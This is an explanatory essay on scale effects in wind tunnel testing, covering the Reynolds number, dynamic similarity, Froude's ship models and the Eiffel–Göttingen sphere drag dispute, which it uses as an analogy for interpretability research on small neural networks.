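# Wind Tunnel Scale Effects and the Trustworthiness of Small-Model Experiments

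## Why engineers and AI researchers experiment on small models

In a small-model experiment, a researcher tests a small version of something that is too large, costly or dangerous to experiment on freely, then applies the results to the full-size object. Aircraft designers have worked this way since the first wind tunnels appeared in the late nineteenth century. Many researchers who study the inner workings of artificial neural networks now analyze very small networks in the hope of learning how the largest ones compute. Both groups assume that the small object behaves like the large one in the respects that matter. In aeronautics, this assumption failed often enough that engineers named the failure scale effect and spent decades measuring it. AI researchers have studied the problem for less time, and the evidence in their field is more scattered.

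In his 1925 lecture *Some Aspects of the Comparison of Model and Full-Scale Tests*, Taylor gave two reasons for aeronautical engineers to test models. Performance is difficult to measure in free flight, and a designer's mistakes put lives at risk. A designer comparing twenty wing shapes cannot build twenty aeroplanes, and should not ask a pilot to risk finding out which of them stalls without warning, but can afford to make twenty wooden wings. Shipbuilders were already testing models, a practice Taylor traced to William Froude, who tested model ships in a long tank of water in his garden at Torquay.

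### How a wind tunnel works

In a wind tunnel, a fan drives air past a stationary scale model (a small physical copy of an aircraft or one of its parts). Earlier experimenters swung their models through still air on a whirling arm, but the model soon passed through its own wake.

Many early tunnels were just long tubes with a propeller inside, usually behind the model. *The Evolution of the Wind Tunnel*, an essay for the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, credits the German physicist Ludwig Prandtl with the main improvements. In 1908 he joined the ends of the tube to form a closed circuit, with vanes to turn the air at the corners and screens and honeycombs to smooth it. His second tunnel, from 1916, had a wide chamber where the air settled before a narrowing nozzle sped it up towards the model.

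The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), NASA's predecessor, started its first tunnel at Langley Field, Virginia, in June 1920. The tunnel was essentially a copy of a ten-year-old English design. NASA (2023), in the documentary history *The Wind and Beyond*, reprints an early description of the equipment, which shows how much care a force measurement took. The model usually stood on a tapered steel spindle that passed through the tunnel wall to a balance outside. A thin brass sleeve shielded most of the spindle from the wind, because any force on the spindle would otherwise be measured as force on the model. A mercury seal closed the gap around the spindle, since even a small air leak disturbed the readings. The operators read the lift from a commercial weighing scale. To find the air speed, they used a pitot tube, which faces the stream and registers the pressure of the oncoming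 air, and a gauge that measured this pressure to a thousandth of an inch of water. They set a wing's angle to within 0.02 degrees by bouncing a beam of light off a small mirror on the model.

The models were precise. A machine cut the thicker wings from maple to within 0.002 inches. A 1/24-scale metal model of the Curtiss JN4H, a training biplane, included the engine, radiator and windshields. The staff left out the wires and fittings because they trusted calculation more than measurement for those parts. Because a real aircraft flies in the wash of its own propeller, they also hung a small propeller in front of the model and drove it by a belt from a motor above the tunnel.

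According to NASA's Glenn Research Center, a complete measurement has six parts: three forces (lift, drag and side force) and three moments, which are the air's tendencies to pitch, roll or yaw the model. Langley could also measure the pressure at up to 18 points at once by connecting small holes in a model's surface to a row of liquid-filled tubes.

### Lift, drag and their coefficients

Lift is the part of the air's force that acts at right angles to the stream, and drag is the part that acts along it. Neither number is of much use by itself, because both grow with the size of the object, the speed and the density of the air. Engineers therefore divide these influences out. The table of symbols in Munk and Diehl, in *The Air Forces on a Model of the Sperry Messenger Airplane*, a NACA report, gives the usual definitions:

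dynamic pressure q = ½ρV²

lift coefficient C_L = L / (qS)

drag coefficient C_D = D / (qS)

Here ρ is the density of the air, V its speed, L the lift, D the drag and S a reference area, normally the wing area.

Munk and Diehl tested a one-tenth-scale model of the Sperry Messenger, a small US Army biplane. The model had a wing area of 0.139 square metres. In one run, in air at ordinary pressure and with the model at zero degrees to the stream, the dynamic pressure was 27.8 kilograms per square metre and the drag coefficient was 0.0701. Multiplying the wing area, dynamic pressure and drag coefficient gives the drag force on the balance, about 0.27 kilograms. The real aircraft is ten times as long, so it has a hundred times the wing area. At the same dynamic pressure and drag coefficient, its drag would be 27 kilograms.

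That prediction holds only if the model and the full-size aircraft have the same coefficient. The coefficient depends on the aircraft's shape and its angle to the airstream, both of which a careful model-maker can reproduce. It also depends on the ratio of the air's friction to its inertia, which changes with size. The resulting change in a force coefficient is called a scale effect.

### The Reynolds number

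The Reynolds number, after the British scientist Osborne Reynolds, puts the comparison into a single figure:

Re = ρVl / μ

For a wing, the length l is usually the chord, the distance from the front edge to the back edge. The viscosity μ measures the fluid's internal friction. The units cancel, so the Reynolds number is a pure number. A high Reynolds number means that inertia, the tendency of moving air to keep its speed and direction, far outweighs friction.

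Friction still affects the flow around an aircraft at Reynolds numbers in the millions, where one might expect it to be negligible, because it acts in a very thin region next to the wing. Air that touches the wing sticks to it, while air a short way out moves at the full speed of the stream. The boundary layer is the air in between, which the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission defines as the layer in which the speed climbs from zero to its constant outer value.

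A boundary layer can be laminar or turbulent. In a laminar layer the air slides along in smooth sheets, like the clear thread of water from a barely opened tap. In a turbulent layer the air also moves irregularly across the main flow, as in the rough white water from a fully open tap. On a flat plate the layer starts out laminar and becomes turbulent further back. The turbulent layer is thicker, yet its speed rises more steeply close to the surface because, as the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission explains, faster air from further out carries energy to the slow air near the wall. This increases friction on the surface, but it also helps the air follow a curved surface for longer before breaking away. On a sphere, the change from a laminar to a turbulent layer can abruptly reduce drag, an effect called the drag crisis.

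Where the boundary layer switches from laminar to turbulent depends on the Reynolds number, so a scale model and an aircraft of exactly the same shape can have different kinds of boundary layer over much of their surface.

The standard example in NACA reports of the time is a model wing with a chord of 3 inches (0.0762 metres) in air at 15°C that moves at 100 miles an hour (44.7 metres per second). Viscosity divided by density is then about 0.0000148 square metres per second, and

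Re = 44.7 × 0.0762 / 0.0000148 ≈ 230,000.

A full-size wing with a chord of 5 feet (1.524 metres), at the same speed and in the same air, has

Re = 44.7 × 1.524 / 0.0000148 ≈ 4,600,000.

Taylor gave a Reynolds number of 4,800,000 for the same full-size wing, probably because he assumed slightly colder air. The full-size wing's Reynolds number is 20 times the model's because its chord is 20 times as long. To match it by speed alone, the operators would have to blow air at the model at 2,000 miles an hour, well above the speed of sound.

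### How far tunnels fell short around 1920

Tunnels also tended to be slower than aircraft, which widened the gap. Margoulis (1921), in *A New Method of Testing Models in Wind Tunnels*, reviewed the laboratories of the time, whose fans took 100 to 300 horsepower. Their models were mostly one-tenth of full size, and he put their Reynolds numbers 15 to 25 times below those of flight. He also reported that the ratio of air speed to the speed of sound in the tunnels was between a third and three-quarters of its value in flight, which in ordinary air means between a third and three-quarters of flying speed. At those speeds, the Reynolds number for a one-tenth model would be 13 to 30 times too low, which fits his estimate.

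NASA gives a milder figure for the Langley tunnel, about one-tenth of the flight value for a 1/20-scale model. This is possible only if the tunnel's air moved about twice as fast as the aircraft. Larger models were not an option there either, because the test section was five feet across and the walls disturbed the flow around models with wingspans above roughly three and a half feet.

Margoulis thought the consequences were severe. He wrote that, in proportion to size, a model's streamlined wires have twice the resistance of the aircraft's and its struts five times, while its wings produce 30 per cent less lift. He concluded that the results had no practical use. But he did not include the tests behind these figures, and he was arguing for his own remedy, a sealed tunnel filled with carbon dioxide. Four years later, with far better measurements, Taylor called the scale effect on wings secondary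 but by no means negligible.

Building larger or faster tunnels offered little help because they needed so much more power. By Margoulis's formula, the power a tunnel needs grows with its diameter to the power 1.75 and with its air speed to the power 2.75, so a tunnel ten times as wide would need about 56 times the power, and one ten times as fast about 560 times. The big tunnels then planned, with up to 1,500 horsepower, would still have fallen short of large aircraft by a factor of eight. More than 20 tunnels were running around the world by 1921, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, and all used air at normal pressure.

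### Neural networks, large and small

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another by a long chain of simple arithmetic. In a language model, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, the input numbers represent a piece of text and the output numbers give the probability of each possible next word or part of a word. The parameters are the numbers that the program multiplies by or adds along the way. During training, a computer runs the network on many examples, measures the error each time, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. The parameters stay fixed after training, but the activations, which are the intermediate results of the arithmetic, change with the input.

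A network with one internal unit can take two inputs, each 0 or 1, and output 1 only when exactly one of them is 1. The unit adds the inputs, subtracts 1, and replaces a negative result with 0. The network then outputs the sum of the inputs minus twice the unit's value. It has six parameters: 1, 1 and −1 for the unit, and 1, 1 and −2 for the output. The unit's value, called its activation, is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The unit therefore represents a feature, a property of the input that a network represents internally, which in this case is "both inputs are 1". The unit and its connection to the output form a circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. This circuit subtracts 2 when both inputs are 1, which makes the output 0. A researcher can test this interpretation by forcing the activation to 0. The output for two 1s then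 becomes 2, and the other three outputs don't change.

Mechanistic interpretability is research of this sort. It explains what a network does by its internal computations, whereas ordinary testing looks only at inputs and outputs. Training sets the network's parameters, so no programmer can say what any one of them is for. Features are harder to find in real networks because a single unit seldom corresponds to one property. Researchers more often look for a direction in the activations, which is a weighted combination of many activations whose value grows when, for example, the text is in French.

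A toy network is a very small network that researchers train on an artificial task so that they can examine its workings in full. The example above would count as one if its parameters came from training. A small network is a real language model much smaller than the leading ones. The usual example is GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which has about 124 million parameters. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was one in 2020. Developers often don't disclose the parameter counts of more recent frontier models.

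Cost alone would have pushed interpretability researchers towards small models. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-2 small takes up a quarter of a gigabyte and runs on a laptop, whereas GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes and needs several specialised processors. Interpretability experiments multiply the expense because a researcher may run the same network thousands of times, switching off a different component each time. With a toy network, researchers can even repeat the training from many random starting points to see whether the same circuit forms again.

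The other obstacle was access, because OpenAI published the parameters of GPT-2 but not those of GPT-3. Without the parameters, outside researchers can send text to a network and read the reply, but they cannot record or change its activations, so they cannot run even the simple test used on the six-parameter network. With the parameters, they can read every activation exactly, whereas the Langley staff had only 18 pressure holes.

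A small network can also be simple enough to analyze completely. A researcher can check everything the six-parameter network does by working through four cases. Nobody can list all the inputs of a language model, but a smaller model still has fewer parts to test. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. These form 10,296 pairs, few enough for a computer to test one by one, while the 9,216 heads of GPT-3 form more than 42 million. In a toy network, the researcher has also designed the task and often knows beforehand what a correct solution has to compute. This makes it possible to tell whether a method of analysis has found the real mechanism or only a plausible explanation.

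## When theory says a scale model must behave like the original

A scale model and an aircraft of the same shape must have the same drag coefficient if a few ratios, including the Reynolds number, are equal for both. Engineers call this condition dynamic similarity. The two flows then have the same pattern and differ only in scale. This result follows from a list of the quantities that influence drag and the fact that physical behaviour does not depend on the choice of units, so it can be derived without knowing how air moves around a wing.

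### The ratios that fix the drag

Physicists call the method dimensional analysis. In his 1925 lecture, Taylor began by listing the quantities that seemed likely to affect the force on a body in a fluid. The table lists them, with the speed of sound in place of the fluid's compressibility, a substitution Taylor made later in the lecture.

| Quantity | Symbol | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Drag | D | kg·m/s² |
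| Size (any one length) | l | m |
| Speed | V | m/s |
| Density of the fluid | ρ | kg/m³ |
| Viscosity of the fluid | μ | kg/(m·s) |
| Speed of sound in the fluid | a | m/s |
| Acceleration of gravity | g | m/s² |

The body's shape and its angle to the stream can be described by pure numbers, such as the ratio of a wing's span to its chord, and an accurate model has the same values.

The table uses only three units: the kilogram, the metre and the second. Since any units will do, an engineer can choose ones that fit the case: the length of the body as the unit of length, the speed of the stream as the unit of speed, and the mass of fluid in a cube one body-length wide as the unit of mass. Size, speed and density then all equal 1, for every model and every aircraft. Only four quantities can still differ, and in the new units their values are:

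- drag: D / (ρV²l²), which is the drag coefficient apart from a factor of one-half and the choice of reference area
- viscosity: μ / (ρVl), which is 1 divided by the Reynolds number
- speed of sound: a / V, which is 1 divided by the Mach number, the ratio of speed to the speed of sound
- gravity: gl / V², which is 1 divided by the square of the Froude number, V / √(gl)

If the list is complete, viscosity, the speed of sound and gravity determine the drag. For a body of given shape and angle, then,

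C_D = F(Re, M, Fr)

where M is the Mach number, Fr the Froude number and F an unknown function. Two bodies for which Re, M and Fr agree must have the same drag coefficient, even if one moves through air and the other through water. The same reasoning applies to lift.

Reynolds (1883) found his ratio by a different route in *An Experimental Investigation of the Circumstances...*, a paper on the flow of water through pipes. In the equations of fluid motion, the inertia terms vary as V²/l and the friction terms as μV/(ρl²), and dividing the first by the second gives ρVl/μ. In his referee's report on the paper, George Gabriel Stokes credited Reynolds with first showing that a relation between size and speed decides whether a fluid moves regularly or in eddies. Rott (1990), in *Note on the History of the Reynolds Number*, traces the name "Reynolds number" to a 1908 lecture by the physicist Arnold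 Sommerfeld.

Lord Rayleigh promoted the idea in aeronautics as first president of the British Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, founded in 1909, according to Sterrett's history of the concept, *Physically Similar Systems*. In 1914 he was still complaining that engineers hesitated to apply it because they doubted that air's very small viscosity could matter. That year Edgar Buckingham, a physicist at the US National Bureau of Standards, set out the general rule that a relation between n quantities involving k independent units reduces to a relation between n − k ratios. Seven quantities and three units leave four ratios, as above. Textbooks call this the Buckingham pi theorem, although MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Buckingham Pi Theorem* notes that A. Vaschy had published it in 1892 and D. Riabouchinsky in 1911.

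### Munk's argument from equal causes

Munk (1921), in *On a New Type of Wind Tunnel*, reached the same conclusion with almost no mathematics. He proposed a tunnel filled with compressed air at a time when some critics considered wind tunnel tests worthless for design.

Munk asked his readers to imagine that every ruler had vanished and that they had no sense of their own size. They could not tell whether they lived in a dwarf world or a giant one, because a length means something only in comparison with another length. Suppose that two bodies of the same shape stand in separate streams, and that nobody carries a ruler from one to the other. An observer can measure length against the body, speed against the stream and mass against the fluid. In a fluid without friction, the observer could not tell the two cases apart, so the flows would have to be similar.

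Viscosity, density and the length of the body together define a speed, μ/(ρl), with which an observer can compare the speed of the stream. Munk called it the Reynolds velocity, and the Reynolds number is the speed of the stream divided by it. If the Reynolds number is 500,000 in one case and 5 million in the other, the two cases really do differ, and Munk thought that the flows must differ too. If the numbers agree and the cases differ only in size, the flows must behave alike, because size by itself is not a real difference and equal causes have equal effects.

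If a scale model and the original match in every dimensionless ratio that governs the flow, such as the Reynolds number, they must have the same coefficients, because they differ only by a change of units. Their coefficients can also be nearly the same when the ratios differ. For example, the drag coefficient of a flat plate held square to the wind hardly changes over a wide range of Reynolds numbers.

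Modern experiments on pipes of very different sizes confirm the guarantee. Bolster, Hershberger and Donnelly (2011), in *Dynamic similarity, the dimensionless science*, compared two sets of measurements of the friction between a fluid and a pipe wall. A Princeton team had used a 34-metre pipe that weighed about 25 tons and held air at up to 187 atmospheres. A group in Oregon, led by Donnelly, had used a 28-centimetre tube that weighed about an ounce, filling it with liquid helium to reach the highest Reynolds numbers. Where the two ranges of Reynolds number overlapped, the friction coefficients agreed to within about 2 per cent. However, an aircraft's shape is harder to copy than that of a long, smooth, straight pipe.

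### What equal ratios leave open

The derivation does not determine the function F. Reynolds found his ratio without solving the equations of motion, and he acknowledged that he could not tell from them how the flow depended on it. A test at a Reynolds number of 460,000 is therefore a reliable guide to flight at 4,600,000 only if the coefficient stays much the same in between. Dimensional analysis cannot establish whether it does, so engineers have to measure F, much as AI developers have to fit their scaling rules to measurements on neural networks of increasing size.

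The derivation also does not require F to be smooth. Reynolds drew water from a glass tank through glass tubes about four and a half feet long and let in a thin streak of dye. At low speeds the streak ran straight down the tube. As he raised the speed in small steps, the dye at some point suddenly mixed with the water, well down the tube, and filled the rest of it with colour. By the light of an electric spark he could see that the coloured mass consisted of eddies. He had wondered whether the eddies would start small and grow with the speed, but they did not. The critical speed was almost exactly inversely proportional to the diameter of the tube, and it fell as the water became warmer and less viscous. Both results are expected if the change happens at a fixed value of ρVl/μ.

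Reynolds got a consistent critical value, though, only by taking great care to keep the water in the tank still and at an even temperature. Thermopedia, an online engineering reference, gives a critical Reynolds number of 11,800 to 14,300 for his tubes, but a lower critical value of about 2,000 for smooth pipes in general. At a Reynolds number of 5,000, then, water may flow smoothly or turbulently, depending on how disturbed it is when it enters the pipe.

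Munk knew that model tests at the same Reynolds number sometimes gave quite different results. He answered that the law allows more than one possible flow at a given Reynolds number, as long as the same flows are possible in every case with that number. Some flows depend on what happened just before. At a given angle, the air may move around a wing differently depending on whether the wing has just tilted up or down to that angle. Engineers can study this effect, called hysteresis, on a model. Other flows are so sensitive that a tiny change in the shape, the smoothness of the surface or the turbulence of the air will alter them. Munk argued that the full-size aircraft would be just as sensitive, so two apparently identical aeroplanes might behave differently, and a model test that revealed this would be useful.

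This defence works for which flows are possible, but a designer also needs to know which one will occur. If the air in a tunnel is always more turbulent than the open air, the tunnel may produce one flow every time while the aircraft produces the other. Later in the same paper, Munk also claimed that errors from turbulence, model supports and tunnel walls are small whenever their causes are small. That is hard to reconcile with the sensitive flows he had described.

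The guarantee also depends on a complete list of quantities. Buckingham explained in a letter to Rayleigh, which Sterrett quotes, that physics enters only in the choice of variables and that everything after that is logic. A missing variable therefore can't be detected from the logic alone. Taylor named two that he might have included, the nature of the surface and the size of the eddies in the tunnel's air. Turbulence in the airstream had already caused laboratories in Paris and Göttingen to disagree over the drag of spheres. Thomas Stanton and J. R. Pannell of Britain's National Physical Laboratory pointed out in 1914 that two bodies have the same shape only if their roughness matches too. Strictly, the bumps on a one-tenth model should be a tenth as high as those on the aircraft.

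Buckingham added that two systems are similar only with respect to a particular relation, and that they may behave differently in another experiment. He was replying to the physicist Richard Tolman, who had proposed in 1914 that someone could in principle build a miniature universe in which no observer would notice any difference from the real one. A wooden model wing with the right drag coefficient does not show whether the real wing will break. Galileo had made the point about strength in 1638, when he argued that a beam enlarged equally in every dimension cannot carry a proportionately larger load.

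### When the ratios conflict

Even with the right list of ratios, an engineer may not be able to match them all at once. Suppose a one-tenth model of an aeroplane that flies at 100 miles an hour is tested in ordinary air. The density and viscosity are the same for both, so the model needs an airspeed of 1,000 miles an hour to match the aeroplane's Reynolds number. Sound travels at about 760 miles an hour in air at 15°C, so the aeroplane's Mach number is 0.13 and the model's would be 1.3. Shock waves would form around the model, and its drag coefficient would be of little use. Matching the Froude number requires a speed of only 32 miles an hour. Taylor concluded that if all three ratios matter, neither the size nor the speed can change, and model tests have no value for prediction.

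Engineers avoid this conclusion by arguing that some of the ratios hardly matter. Gravity has practically no effect on the flow around a body deep inside a fluid, where there is no surface for waves to form on. Compressibility has little effect well below the speed of sound. At 100 miles an hour, air that comes to rest against the front of a wing becomes only about 1 per cent denser.

Munk gave a reason to treat viscosity differently from compressibility, though both look negligible at first sight. As a fluid's compressibility approaches zero, its flow smoothly approaches that of an incompressible fluid. But even a very small viscosity still acts in the boundary layer, and what happens there can change the character of the whole flow.

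According to Bolster and colleagues, engineers usually neglect compressibility up to half the speed of sound, or about 380 miles an hour. Even at that speed, the one-tenth model would have only 38 per cent of the aeroplane's Reynolds number. Munk gave the speed of the Zeppelin Company's latest tunnel in Germany as 110 miles an hour.

High speed would also overload the model. At 1,000 miles an hour, if we ignore shock waves, the air would press on each square inch of the model a hundred times as hard as on the full-size aeroplane. The model has a hundredth of the area, so the total force on it would be the same as on the aeroplane.

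The other ways out change the model or the fluid:

A larger model can be tested at a lower speed, and a half-scale model needs only 200 miles an hour. By Munk's formulas, a larger tunnel also needs less power to reach a given Reynolds number in ordinary air, because the air can move more slowly. But the building must then hold something close to a complete aircraft.

The ratio of viscosity to density is 13 times smaller in water than in air, so the one-tenth model would need a speed of only 77 miles an hour in water. But water is about 800 times as dense as air, so at that speed the model would have to bear about five times the force on the real aeroplane. Munk rejected water because of these forces and the power needed to pump it. Margoulis favoured carbon dioxide, but Munk thought it improved too little on air to justify a sealed tunnel.

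Cooling makes air both denser and less viscous. At −173°C, the ratio of viscosity to density is about a seventh of its value at 15°C, but the speed of sound is also about 40 per cent lower, which offsets part of the gain. Bolster and colleagues report that a cryogenic tunnel at NASA's Langley Research Center has reached a Reynolds number of about 1 billion, close to that of a 110-metre submarine at 20 knots. A 6-metre model of the submarine, towed through water at 10 knots, would fall short of the full-size submarine's Reynolds number by a factor of 36.

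**Denser gas.** Compressing air raises its density but barely changes its viscosity or, at a given temperature, its speed of sound. At 100 miles an hour in air at ten atmospheres, the one-tenth model therefore has the same Reynolds number and Mach number as the aeroplane at that speed, and the total force on it is a tenth of the aeroplane's. Munk also calculated that, for a given Reynolds number and a given load on each square inch of the model, a tunnel at four times the pressure can be half as wide, run at half the speed and use an eighth of the power. The NACA's variable-density tunnel of 1923 put his proposal into practice.

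### Froude's ship models

Shipbuilders could not ignore gravity, because much of a ship's power goes into making waves. A one-sixteenth scale model in water must move at a quarter of the ship's speed to match its Froude number, but at 16 times the ship's speed to match its Reynolds number. The naval architect John Scott Russell had tested many small models and concluded that they could not help him predict how large ships behave.

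William Froude settled for partial similarity, in which the experimenter matches the ratio that matters most and corrects for the others. He treated a ship's resistance as the sum of wave-making resistance and friction. He towed the model at the speed that gave it the ship's Froude number, measured the total resistance, and subtracted the model's friction, which he calculated from tests on flat surfaces. He scaled the remaining wave-making resistance up to the size of the ship and added the friction calculated for the ship.

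Suppose a one-sixteenth-scale model of a ship has a resistance of 10 newtons, 6 from friction and 4 from waves. The ship is four times as fast and has 256 times the surface area, so if its resistance coefficients were the same as the model's, its resistance would be 16 × 256 = 4,096 times as large, or about 41,000 newtons. But the ship's Reynolds number is 64 times the model's, and its friction coefficient is lower. If the friction coefficient is half the model's, the ship's resistance is about 12,300 newtons from friction and 16,400 from waves, or 28,700 in total. Scaling up the model's total resistance would therefore overestimate the ship's by 43 per cent.

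The British Admiralty checked the method on a real ship, HMS Greyhound, and Sterrett reports that the measurements confirmed Froude's predictions from a one-sixteenth model. The method still rests on the assumption that waves and friction don't affect each other. Taylor, who had designed ships for the US Navy, called it inexact and pointed out that the friction figures came from small surfaces at low speeds. He thought the method was ultimately justified because its predictions substantially agreed with the performance of full-size ships.

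Aeronautical engineers make similar compromises. Taylor noted that they could test wires and struts separately, at Reynolds numbers much closer to those of flight than a whole-aeroplane model could reach. Gravity also matters when a model flies freely, because its weight affects its path. For such tests, *Similitude requirements and scaling relationships as applied to model testing* bases the model's speed on the Froude number when compressibility is negligible and on the Mach number when it is not.

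## Why Paris and Göttingen measured different drag on spheres

Partial similarity works only if the engineer knows which ratios matter. In 1912, laboratories in Paris and Göttingen found that they did not know this even for a sphere, when their drag coefficients differed by a factor of more than two. A sphere ought to be the easiest body to test, because it has no angle to the stream, a craftsman can copy its shape at any size, and at ordinary tunnel speeds its drag coefficient should depend only on the Reynolds number.

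### The dispute

Gustave Eiffel took up aerodynamics after he retired from engineering. From 1903 he dropped test bodies down a cable from his tower in Paris, and in 1909 he opened a wind tunnel at its foot with air speeds of up to 18 metres per second. He soon replaced it with one at Auteuil that reached 30. Prandtl's 1908 tunnel in Göttingen, used mainly to test model airships, reached only about 10.

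Around 1911 Eiffel published a drag coefficient for a sphere. Dryden's *Reduction of Turbulence in Wind Tunnels* gives it as about 0.18. A year later Otto Föppl, of Prandtl's laboratory in Göttingen, wrote that Eiffel's value was obviously an error, probably a misprint, and that the true value was 0.44. According to Eckert's *Ludwig Prandtl and the growth of fluid mechanics in Germany* (2017), the Göttingen group supposed that Eiffel had left out a factor of 2. This was an easy mistake to make because coefficients had no standard definition. The coefficients in Bacon and Reid's NACA report *The Resistance of Spheres in Wind Tunnels and in Air* (1924), for example, are twice as large as NACA's old ones, according to its list of symbols. But doubling Eiffel's figure gives only 0.36, still well below Föppl's.

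Eiffel replied the same year. He had tested spheres of several diameters over a range of speeds. At low speeds his drag coefficients agreed with Göttingen's, but above a critical speed they dropped by nearly half. The drop occurred at about 12 metres per second for a sphere 16.2 centimetres across, and at lower speeds for larger spheres. Eiffel argued that Föppl had not seen the drop because the air in Göttingen moved too slowly.

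In October 1913 Prandtl visited the Auteuil laboratory with his former student Theodore von Kármán, and Eiffel later sent him the plans of his fan. Prandtl's group modified their own tunnel, which included fitting a nozzle, and raised its speed from 10 to 23 metres per second. They then found the same sudden fall in drag, now known as the drag crisis.

Eiffel's measurements were therefore sound, but his explanation was incomplete. At the critical speed, his 16.2-centimetre sphere had a Reynolds number of

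Re = 12 × 0.162 / 0.0000148 ≈ 130,000.

Bacon and Reid put the critical Reynolds number in Göttingen's air at about 300,000. To reach it there, the same sphere would have needed a wind of 27 metres per second, more than twice Eiffel's critical speed. A 20-centimetre sphere reaches a Reynolds number of 130,000 at 9.6 metres per second, which the old Göttingen tunnel could just manage, but it would have shown nothing unusual there. Between 130,000 and 300,000, the two laboratories had different drag coefficients for the same shape at the same Reynolds number. Dimensional analysis rules this out if the Reynolds number is the only ratio that matters, so some other quantity must also have affected the drag.

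### How a turbulent boundary layer lowers the drag

Prandtl explained the fall by what happens in the boundary layer. Air comes to rest at the front of a sphere, then speeds up and loses pressure as it flows round the sides. The pressure is lowest near the sphere's widest part. Further back, the air flows into rising pressure, which slows it as a hill slows a ball rolling up it. Outside the boundary layer, the air is fast enough to keep going. Inside, friction has already slowed it, and close to the surface it soon stops and begins to flow backwards. The reversed air piles up and forces the oncoming stream away from the surface, which engineers call separation.

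A laminar boundary layer separates roughly 90 degrees from the front of the sphere, leaving a low-pressure wake about as wide as the sphere. The difference between the high pressure in front and the low pressure behind causes most of the drag.

A turbulent layer draws energy from the faster air outside it, so it can travel further into the rising pressure, to about 130 degrees from the front. The circle of separation there is 77 per cent as wide as the sphere, so it encloses 59 per cent of the frontal area. The wake is narrower, and the pressure in it is also higher. Dryden, Schubauer and colleagues (1937), in *Measurements of Intensity and Scale of Wind-Tunnel Turbulence*, compared the pressure at a hole in the front of a sphere with the pressure towards the back. The difference was about 1.4 times the dynamic pressure before the change and 0.9 times after it. The pressure at the front hole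 is always one dynamic pressure above that of the undisturbed stream. The pressure at the back therefore rose from 0.4 dynamic pressures below that of the stream to 0.1 above it, and the suction on the rear of the sphere disappeared.

A turbulent layer creates more friction at the surface, but friction is a small part of the drag on a body as blunt as a sphere. Dryden and colleagues gave the total drag coefficient as about 0.5 before the fall and about 0.1 after it. The fall can be so steep that the drag force decreases as the wind gets stronger. In one of Bacon and Reid's runs, the drag on a 20-centimetre sphere was 0.104 kilograms at about 13 metres per second and 0.090 kilograms at about 21. An engineer who extrapolated from slower tests would have expected 0.26 kilograms at the higher speed. Extrapolating from small neural networks to larger ones carries the same risk if a property changes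 abruptly as the networks grow.

### The wire and the screen

If Prandtl was right, anything that made the boundary layer turbulent early should reduce the drag, even at the same speed. In 1914 he tested this by placing a thin wire ring around the sphere, a little in front of its widest part. Bacon and Reid give the wire's thickness as one millimetre, reportedly more than that of the boundary layer. The drag fell to values like Eiffel's, although an extra obstacle would normally increase it, and smoke in the stream showed that the wake had narrowed.

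The speed, the air and the sphere's diameter were unchanged, and therefore so was the Reynolds number. If the drag crisis depended on speed alone, the wire should not have made such a difference. The tunnel walls, which several investigators had blamed for the disagreements between laboratories, had not moved either, so they could not be responsible. The wire lowered the drag by narrowing the wake, which the smoke made visible.

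Carl Wieselsberger, one of Prandtl's assistants, avoided the objection that a sphere with a wire around it is no longer a sphere by leaving the sphere bare and putting an open-mesh screen across the stream in front of it. Dryden reports that this also gave results like Eiffel's. The screen did not touch the sphere, so it could affect the drag only through the air, which it filled with small eddies.

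The measurements differed because of stream turbulence, the velocity fluctuations in a tunnel's air before it reaches the model. These fluctuations disturb the boundary layer and make it turbulent at a lower Reynolds number. Bacon and Reid describe Eiffel's air as very turbulent and Göttingen's as unusually smooth, which fits their critical Reynolds numbers of 130,000 and 300,000 respectively. Reynolds had found the same effect in pipes, where the critical value depended on how still the water was before it entered. Both laboratories measured drag accurately in their own air but mistook the results for a property of spheres in general.

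### Spheres in other tunnels and in free air

Bacon and Reid, who worked at NACA's Langley laboratory, reviewed eleven earlier sets of sphere experiments. The results disagreed so much, they wrote, that "one really hesitates to consult the tabular records." They suspected that both turbulence and the way experimenters held the sphere contributed to the disagreements, so they tested the two separately.

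The supports greatly affected the measured drag. In Bacon and Reid's tests, a 20-centimetre sphere held only from behind had a drag coefficient of 0.09 at a Reynolds number of 330,000. When they attached a wire less than half a millimetre thick to its side, at right angles to the stream, the coefficient rose to 0.19, although the wire's own drag was at most 3 or 4 per cent of the total. A rod that held the sphere from the side could raise the drag to more than 2.5 times its original value. Bacon and Reid based their coefficients on the square of the diameter, and those given here have been converted to the usual basis of frontal area.

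Prandtl's wire had reduced the drag and this one doubled it, but the results are compatible. At a Reynolds number of 330,000, the sphere in the Langley tunnel was already past the drag crisis, with a turbulent boundary layer that stayed attached along its rear. An extra wire could no longer reduce the drag, and it made the flow separate too early. Bacon and Reid regretted that the Göttingen experimenters had not checked the effect of their own supporting wires. Eiffel's coefficients also differed between the spheres he hung from wires and those he held from behind on a rod.

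To test the effect of turbulence, the Langley pair kept the 20-centimetre sphere on its rear support and changed what stood upstream. With nothing in front of the sphere, its drag coefficient fell past 0.3, roughly the middle of the drop, at a Reynolds number of about 250,000. Behind a honeycomb of fine tubes this happened at about 175,000, and behind a wire screen 40 centimetres upstream at about 160,000. With the screen only 20 centimetres away, the coefficient was already below 0.3 in the slowest run, at 125,000. (These Reynolds numbers are recalculated from the forces and dynamic pressures in the pair's tables, because those printed beside the screen results appear to belong to a 15-centimetre sphere.) The same sphere in the same tunnel could thus have a critical Reynolds number anywhere from 250,000 to less than half of that.

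Bacon and Reid also suggested that the size of the eddies might matter as well as their strength. Two spheres of different sizes in the same tunnel meet the same eddies, which are larger relative to the smaller sphere, so the two flows are not strictly similar. As evidence, they reported that a 15- and a 20-centimetre sphere gave matching curves behind the fine honeycomb but noticeably different ones without it. Their tables support this less well than their text suggests, because in both conditions the coefficients differ by about a quarter in the middle of the fall and agree closely after it. Experiments with better instruments nevertheless confirmed the idea in the 1930s.

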